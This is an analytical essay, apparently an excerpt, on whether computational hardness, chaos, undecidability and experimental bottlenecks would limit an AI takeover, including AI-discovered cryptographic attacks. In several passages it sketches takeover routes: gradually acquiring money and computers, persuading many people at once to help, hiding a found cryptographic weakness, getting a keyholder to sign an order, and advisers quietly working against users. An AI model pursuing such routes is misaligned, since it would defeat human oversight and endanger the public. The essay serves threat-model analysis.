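An agent that can act doesn't always need a long forecast. You can't predict which way a broom balanced on your palm would fall if you held your hand still, but you can keep it upright by making small corrections. If an error doubles every day, halving it every day keeps it under control indefinitely. In a forum discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter similarly argues that an AI asked to solve a problem would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

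Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because a small push can grow into a large effect. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) tested this on Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations that behaves a little like the atmosphere. Small, local and occasional pushes greatly reduced the most extreme values.

Real weather is much harder to steer, because choosing the right push requires predicting its effect. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) notes that unpredictable systems are generally difficult to control, and that even experiments that assumed a perfect model could not reliably find small pushes that exploit chaos. An AI would also need sensors and machinery in the right places. So chaos firmly limits long forecasts, but how much it limits control depends on how often an agent can observe the system and correct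 it.

### Facts that only experiments can supply

Some facts don't follow from anything people have already recorded. For example, the Standard Model of particle physics doesn't determine the mass of the Higgs boson. Physicists could measure it only in 2012, with a collider that had taken about ten years to build. If P equalled NP and the algorithm were practical, a computer could quickly find the simplest efficient theories that fit all the existing data. But if two theories fit equally well and disagree about an experiment that nobody has done, someone would still have to do the experiment to choose between them.

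Good design can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 chemicals kills a certain kind of cell. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Instead, we can number the chemicals from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and make ten mixtures. The first contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each digit of the deadly chemical's number is 1 if the corresponding mixture kills the cells and 0 if it doesn't, so ten tests identify the chemical.

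We can run all ten tests at the same time. Nine tests can't be enough, because nine yes-or-no results have only 512 possible patterns. If the cells take a week to die, even the best design takes a week.

Random variation also limits how small a clinical trial can be. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of dying within five years from 10% to 9%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to detect this reliably. An AI might manage with fewer by choosing patients at higher risk, or by finding a change in the blood that predicts who will die. Checking that prediction would normally take five years, unless a hospital had stored blood samples from patients and already knew whether they had survived that long.

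Simulation can replace an experiment when we know the relevant laws and can measure the starting conditions, which is why engineers crash simulated cars. AlphaFold can save biologists from measuring a protein's structure, but only because laboratories had already measured so many others. A simulation can't reveal a side effect that depends on a protein nobody has discovered.

There is no general figure for how much a superintelligence could speed up science. It could run many experiments in parallel, skip the uninformative ones and find things in old data that people had missed. But if an experiment required waiting for a patient to age, these methods wouldn't shorten the wait. Experiments on software can be much quicker, so this limit may slow medicine far more than it slows AI research.

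### Undecidability and the containment argument

Some problems can't be solved by any algorithm, fast or slow. One is Turing's halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong. H therefore can't exist, and even a superintelligence couldn't write it.

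*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the undecidability of the halting problem to argue that no containment method can work. The proof assumes a checker that can tell whether any program, run on any input, will harm humans. The checker is given a program that runs a harmless calculation and then does something harmful, so it causes harm if and only if the calculation stops. A perfect checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect checker exists.

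The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is plainly harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the proof to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program and may receive any input. But an ordinary phone can also run any program that fits in its memory, and they acknowledge that people use phones every day with justified confidence.

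Their definition of containment is also unusually strict, because it requires the control system to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The halting problem doesn't prevent a cautious operator from running only programs that come with a proof of safety and refusing all others, including many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that the techniques for proving programs safe work only on very restricted programs, which would be no use for problems such as epidemics or climate change. That may be true of today's techniques, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

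They also say that a checker must simulate the program to know what it will do, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. They discuss "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping, and mention a six-state machine that stops after more than 10^36534 steps. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe could not have simulated it step by step. Researchers know it stops because they found patterns in its behaviour that let them skip ahead.

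Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that about 40 cases remained unsolved for five-state machines. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the last of them and proved that the record of 47,176,870 steps is the maximum. People now know which of the about 17 trillion five-state machines stop when started on a blank tape, even though no algorithm can answer the question for machines of every size.

The halting problem is decidable for any real computer cut off from the outside world, because its memory is finite. A machine with 400 bits of memory has 2^400 possible states, so it must either stop or repeat a state within that many steps. But 2^400 steps is more than Lloyd's total for the universe, so running the machine until it stops or repeats a state isn't a practical method.

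None of this shows that anyone could contain a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that someone has already written an exact definition of harm in a programming language. Writing that definition for a real system could be harder than checking the program.

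## What a takeover would require, and how much of it rests on hard problems

Computational hardness would protect people from a takeover only if an AI had to solve hard problems to carry one out, and only if solving them slightly better than people do gained it little. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen sets out the full argument that complexity makes AI weak in eight steps. The first three are about computation: most of an agent's tasks are hard, so even the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals. The other five are about consequences:

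4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AIs will change little.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises. SAT solvers, protein folding and the autumn's proofs all count against the first three. They also count against an argument he quotes from Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former technology chief, that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who can make progress on them "need never fear for lack of work". Myhrvold mentioned that computers had already mastered chess and Go, but those games, when generalized to boards of any size, are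 hard in the sense he meant.

### How small advantages add up

Gwern objects to step 4, arguing that a small advantage can decide a competition. One of his examples is a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste from its planning. Suppose the company takes in $100 million a year and spends $97 million, including $60 million on transport. If better routing cuts the transport bill by 2%, the company saves $1.2 million and its profit rises by 40%, from $3 million to $4.2 million.

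Step 4 still holds for many tasks. A farmer who waters crops 1% more efficiently saves only 1% of the water. The step fails when rivals compete for the same thing, as an AI would with the people trying to stop it.

Gwern tests step 5 with chess ratings. Magnus Carlsen's peak Elo rating was about 2882, while Komodo, probably the best program in 2016, had a rating of 3358. If d is the gap between two players, the stronger one's expected score per game is

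1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 476 points, this comes to about 94%. Gwern treats that as a 94% chance of winning each game. Komodo would then win about 99.8% of five-game matches, because it would have to lose at least three games to lose a match.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so Komodo's 94% could mean that it wins 88% of games and draws the other 12%. Carlsen's best possible result would then be to draw all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches. Much smaller advantages also add up, but over more games. A player who wins 55% of games wins a majority of 101 games about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 games about 99.9% of the time.

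But this works only if the stronger side can survive losing sometimes. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each of which succeeds 94% of the time, and any failure would lead people to shut the AI down. The whole plan then succeeds only 29% of the time. An AI that millions of people use and trust could perhaps survive some failures, because they would look like ordinary mistakes, but an AI trying to escape from a guarded computer might have only one chance.

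Step 7 doesn't account for how easily software can be copied. Gwern points out that producing a world-champion Go player takes millions of children to choose from and at least 15 years of training, while a second AlphaZero takes only another computer. Many copies of an AI no more capable than one competent person could change the world without any copy solving a larger problem than people can.

Gwern quotes Aaronson as saying that machines need only better heuristics than ours. Aaronson also says that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. We therefore can't use it to infer how far apart their abilities are. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

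### Reasons to expect small gains over humans

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman agree that AI will far outdo people at many tasks, but doubt this would let it take over. In *AI will change the world, but won't take over it by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), they argue that extra processing power brings diminishing returns as plans get longer, because the world is too unpredictable. Chief executives and heads of state need good judgement, but they aren't usually the cleverest people. On this view, an AI's advantage would mostly be in short-term tasks such as writing code. People could use AI tools for those tasks and keep making the long-term decisions. An AI with long-term plans of its own would then face opponents who had equally good tools and could plan nearly as well.

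Barak and Edelman are right about the limits of long forecasts, which fail for much the same reason that weather forecasts fail after a few weeks. But an agent can gain power without a long forecast. A chess program choosing its tenth move usually can't calculate as far as a checkmate on move 60, so it picks a move that tends to improve its position and searches again on its next turn. An AI could similarly acquire money and computers this month and decide next month what to do with them.

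It is also doubtful that the tools would be equally good in practice. People might not notice if their AI advisers were quietly working against them, especially in work they couldn't check. The evidence about leaders comes from humans, who differ much less from one another than they would from a superintelligence.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) predict that few real-world tasks will be like chess, where there was a lot of room to improve on the best humans. Their two examples are tasks that matter for a takeover. They think AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

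Forecasting probably has a ceiling of this kind. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. Forecasters are often graded by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and a decent one who says 60% has 0.22, so even perfect forecasting would improve the score by only 0.01.

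The same gain matters more in a competition, though. If a betting market prices the candidate at 60%, someone who knows the real chance is 70% makes an average profit of 17% on each bet. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the ceiling, a superintelligence could get rich from the last hundredth of a point.

Their prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interests, which an AI seeking power might never need to do. It could offer useful work in exchange for money and access, and the people who accepted might each be better off, at least for a while.

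Keith Adams's Pebblebed essay of April 2026 objects that claims about what a superintelligence could do rest on intuition, because "intelligence" has no technical definition. He wants people to argue instead about hardness, which has a definition and settled theorems. He thinks a government should have a formal argument at least as rigorous as complexity theory before it nationalises an industry or bans a branch of research. He also complains that people start by granting the AI godlike powers of computation and then discuss only whether it could act in the physical world.

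Adams's complaint about vague claims is fair, but hardness is a property of problems and doesn't rank the agents that try to solve them. The same theorem about 3-SAT applies to a mouse, a person and a supercomputer, so we can't use it to predict which of them would win a contest. Anyone who says that hard problems would constrain an AI has to show that its plans would require solving them. Adams's examples are finding the shortest tour, satisfying a formula and packing a bag with the most valuable items, none of which is an obvious step in a takeover.

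### What makes each task difficult

Takeover scenarios tend to involve the same few tasks. Any of them might be difficult because it takes too much computation, because the AI lacks information, or because a physical step takes time.

Finding flaws in software is partly a hard computational problem. An attacker needs an input that passes every check before the faulty line, and finding one is a satisfiability problem. A programmer could make this as hard as breaking a cipher by putting the line behind a one-way function, but programmers don't deliberately protect their mistakes this way, and ordinary inputs often reach them. Defenders also have to find every flaw to stop an attacker who needs only one.

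In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software researchers tested it on. Computational hardness therefore gives little protection against such attacks. An AI with its own copy of a program can test a suspected flaw in seconds, so physical time is hardly a constraint. Lack of information is a bigger one, for instance when the program runs only on someone else's machines. Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws first, but they also have to install the fixes.

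Persuasion involves no known problem that takes an enormous search. An AI trying to persuade someone usually lacks information about them, such as what they want and whom they trust. It can get some of this by talking to them, which takes time because people read and reply slowly. But it can talk to many people at once. If only one person in a thousand would agree to some request, an AI that asked a million people would get about a thousand helpers, though any of the million could report it.

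Planning is computationally hard in general, but existing software works well when given all the facts. Gwern cites 2012 work by Jussi Rintanen, who translated planning problems into logical formulas. One problem, about airport traffic, had 13,840 possible actions. Rintanen's planner showed that no plan of 65 time steps would work and found one of 85, using a formula with 1.46 million variables and more than 141 million clauses.

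Real plans usually fail for lack of information. One commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* gives the example of predicting how people will react to your plan without knowing who will notice it. More computing power can't settle that in advance, but an AI that watched what people did could adjust its plan.

Designing molecules involves all three kinds of difficulty. Chemistry was Naam's main example of a problem that has stayed hard even though computing has become trillions of times cheaper since the 1950s. He says that even the fastest and least accurate simulation methods take time proportional to N² for a molecule of N atoms. With a trillion times more computing, such a method can handle molecules a million times larger. A more accurate method that takes time proportional to N^7 can handle molecules about 50 times larger, and one that takes 2^N steps can handle only 40 more atoms.

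Protein folding shows that an AI can sometimes skip such a simulation by learning from past measurements. But it can't learn everything a new molecule will do in a body from those measurements, so someone still has to make the molecule and test it, which can take months.

The basic version of running an economy is tractable, even though it looks like the largest computation of all. Suppose a planner chooses how much to make of each of 10 million products, and every limit is a weighted sum of those amounts, so that the problem is a linear program. A method that takes n^3.5 steps for n products would need about 3 × 10^24 steps, or 37 days on a machine that does 10^18 steps a second. Solving the problem with real data would be quicker, because making one product uses only a few others.

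Decisions such as whether to build a factory make the planning problem NP-hard, since half a factory is useless. But markets don't find the best plan either. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner's real difficulty is that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A planner can't look up what a shopper would accept instead of butter if the shopper has never had to choose. An AI could learn a lot of this by watching sales, but it would still have to wait for builders to finish the factories.

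### Breaking encryption

Encryption is different from these tasks because its designers choose hard problems on purpose. A symmetric cipher, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), lets two people who already share a secret key exchange encrypted messages. Public-key encryption also works for strangers, because anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, and only the matching private key can decrypt it. Digital signatures use the private key for signing and the published key for checking. Basu and Sabin note that signatures authenticate transactions, identities and software, so an attacker who broke them could forge all three.

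A private key can work as a shortcut only if the underlying problem has a lot of mathematical structure, and that structure may also help attackers. Pimpale (September 2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might break.

By then Anthropic's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic, the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The researcher working with it wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

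For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 units to 2^38. If each unit took a billionth of a second, an attack that would have taken 585 years would now take less than five minutes. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no real systems at risk.

The attack still takes exponential time, so it didn't move the problem into an easier complexity class, but it was enough to make HAWK's designers withdraw the scheme. Users could restore the original security by doubling the size of the keys, but small keys were one of HAWK's attractions. The withdrawal came about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), although Anthropic had told the designers about the problem in June.

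The same model also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, which scrambles each message seven times instead of the full ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. Even the improved attack is impossible to carry out, because the attacker would need to have 2^105 chosen messages encrypted. The model found the idea in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

Doubling a key's length is normally a powerful defence. If an attack takes 2^n steps for a key of length n, doubling n squares the attacker's work while the user's work grows by a modest factor. The defence is much weaker if the attack takes only n^(log n) steps. Ignoring constants, that is 2^64 steps at n = 256 and 2^81 at n = 512, so doubling n multiplies the attacker's work by only 2^17.

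In November, Anthropic's models found an attack with this kind of growth on certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, rely on such lattices. Outside cryptographers assessed the result in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer and would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. The hidden constants must therefore multiply the exponent of 64 by more than 15. Older attacks on the same standards need far less computation but are also beyond practical reach.

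CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards themselves easier to break. It also mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its standards. But Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

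Other findings may matter sooner. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that some of the algorithms AI was about to discover would break cryptosystems already in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in faulty software. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, have nothing to do with the lattice results and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

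No public-key system has been proven secure, and even P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee that a secure one could exist. So Adams was mistaken, even before the announcement, to write in April that serious people mostly weren't worried about AI defeating cryptography because complexity theory is such a strong mathematical edifice. Cryptographers trust a system mainly because many people have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that such testing strengthens cryptography. If AI does much of the testing, a few months of failed attacks may become stronger evidence of security than decades of failed human attempts were.

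The defence still seems to be working, because people can replace a weak system. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, after previously expecting the move to take several years. The US government is slower, and Matishak and Martin report that an executive order from June gave agencies until 2035 to switch, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) has now urged the most sensitive networks to speed up. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and no new standard can protect those messages.

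The two companies reported what they found, which gave defenders time to prepare. A hostile AI that found a similar weakness would keep it secret, and might have years to use it before everyone had switched to something else. This is the clearest way an advance on a hard problem could help a takeover.

But an AI might not need one. Gwern describes how the NSA got around encryption, according to the documents Edward Snowden leaked, by tampering with computers in the post, tapping cables between data centres and stealing keys. He concludes that the difficulty of factoring large numbers is often among the least important influences on whether a system is secure. This also weakens Adams's proposal to use hard problems to confine AI. Even if a secure signature scheme stopped an AI from forging an order, the AI could still persuade the person with the key to sign one.

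### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Heuristica is one of five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. Each world allows different codes.

| World | What is true there | Codes that rely on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as good in practice | None |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but problems in NP are easy on average | None |
| Pessiland | Some problems in NP are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | None |
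| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Symmetric ciphers and signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All the kinds in use today |

Impagliazzo explained the differences with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a boy embarrassed his teacher by solving a long sum almost at once. In the story, the teacher wants revenge by giving Gauss a problem he can't solve and then showing the class the answer. In Pessiland, the teacher can find problems that Gauss can't solve, but can't solve them either. In Minicrypt, the teacher can make up a hard problem together with its answer. In Cryptomania, the teacher and another pupil can agree on a problem and its answer by talking aloud in front of Gauss, who still can't solve it.

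If we put a superintelligence in Gauss's place, Pessiland is the worst of the five worlds for everyone. People would have no secure codes that depend on hard problems, and the AI still couldn't solve many of the problems it met. An old code, the one-time pad, would stay secure in all five worlds. It combines the message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. For every possible message of that length, some key would produce the same encrypted text, so even unlimited computing power can't show which message is the real one. But the sender and receiver must exchange the key beforehand.

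Nobody knows which of these worlds we live in. The December findings appear to concern systems that the post-quantum standards will replace, and we could still be in Cryptomania after losing some public-key systems, as long as one secure system exists. If every public-key system failed, we might be in Minicrypt. Armies and banks could still share keys in person, and software companies could still sign their updates, but strangers would have no secure way to agree on a key over the internet.

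In June, Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that AI and other advances had brought us to "Optiland", where we get most of the benefits of P = NP while our codes remain unbreakable. This is possible because the problems people need to solve are often easy, unlike the ones cryptographers make up. Fortnow wrote this before the attack on HAWK and the December announcement, so "unbreakable" now has some exceptions.

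Optiland would suit an AI seeking power quite well, even though it sounds reassuring. The AI could find good solutions to design and scheduling problems, and the main thing it couldn't do is read other people's messages.

### Four cases for the speed of a takeover

How fast a takeover could happen depends on both the theory and how well heuristics work.

| Case | Codes that rely on hard problems | Design, scheduling and proofs | What would still slow an AI down |
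|---|---|---|---|
| A practical fast algorithm for NP-hard problems | Fail | Best answers to large problems | Missing information, experiments and construction |
| P = NP, but the algorithm is too slow to use | Mostly hold in practice | Depend on heuristics | The same as in the next case |
| P ≠ NP, with strong heuristics | Mostly hold | Good answers to most real problems | All of the above, plus the pace of AI research |
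| P ≠ NP, and many useful problems are hard on average | May hold or fail | Good answers only to small problems | All of the above, plus computation |

Aaronson's 96% confidence in P ≠ NP leaves 4% for the first two cases together.

In the first case, suppose someone found an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 1,000 × n² steps. A formula with a million variables would take 10^15 steps, or a millisecond on the machine that does 10^18 steps a second. The owner could find the best layout for a chip, a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, or the smallest circuit that fits a set of data. Finding such circuits might be a far better way of learning than today's training methods. The algorithm would make an intelligence explosion much more plausible.

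A person or government with such an algorithm could also become very powerful, at least until others found it or stopped relying on codes it could break.

Even this algorithm wouldn't make anyone an unbeatable strategist. Finding a move that works against every possible reply adds a layer to the problem, and the standard way to handle an extra layer is to write the algorithm itself into a larger formula and run the algorithm on that formula. An n² algorithm then takes about n^4 steps for two layers, n^8 for three and n^16 for four. Four layers cover only two moves and two replies, and with n = 1,000 they would take about 10^48 steps. Exact simulations of chemistry might also stay hard, since nobody knows whether an algorithm for NP would help with every quantum calculation.

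If P = NP but the fastest algorithm took n^100 steps, an AI could do nothing it couldn't do before. Basu and Sabin quote Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, who says that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. But people would search hard for a faster algorithm, and AI systems could do much of the searching, so this case could turn into the first one, perhaps with little warning.

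The third case is the closest to what we see in 2026. Hard problems would make an AI a few percent less efficient at some tasks, and they would keep most codes secure. But the speed of a takeover would depend much more on how quickly AI research produced better systems and on how long it took to gather information, run experiments and build things. Complexity classes are little help in predicting whether that would take weeks or decades, because the answer depends on the returns to research.

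Complexity would greatly slow an AI down only in the fourth case. The problems it needed to solve would have to resemble random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold, where solvers struggle with several hundred variables and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about 200 more. The existence of one-way functions wouldn't be enough to put us in this case, because it would imply only that people can make hard problems, not that such problems are common in engineering or politics.

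Human success at engineering is evidence that problems that look intractable may not be. One commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that you might have guessed in advance that people couldn't design a modern computer chip without an impossible amount of trial and error, but they did. The commenter accepts that some technology a superintelligence wanted might be intractable, and that some ciphers would probably defeat it, but doubts that this would limit it much in practice.

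The fourth case would matter most if a takeover required inventions far beyond anything people have made. If existing technology were enough, an AI could avoid the hard problems and rely on being faster and more numerous than its opponents. Human conquerors have taken over countries without solving large instances of NP-hard problems, but they started with armies, and an AI would have to acquire the equivalent.
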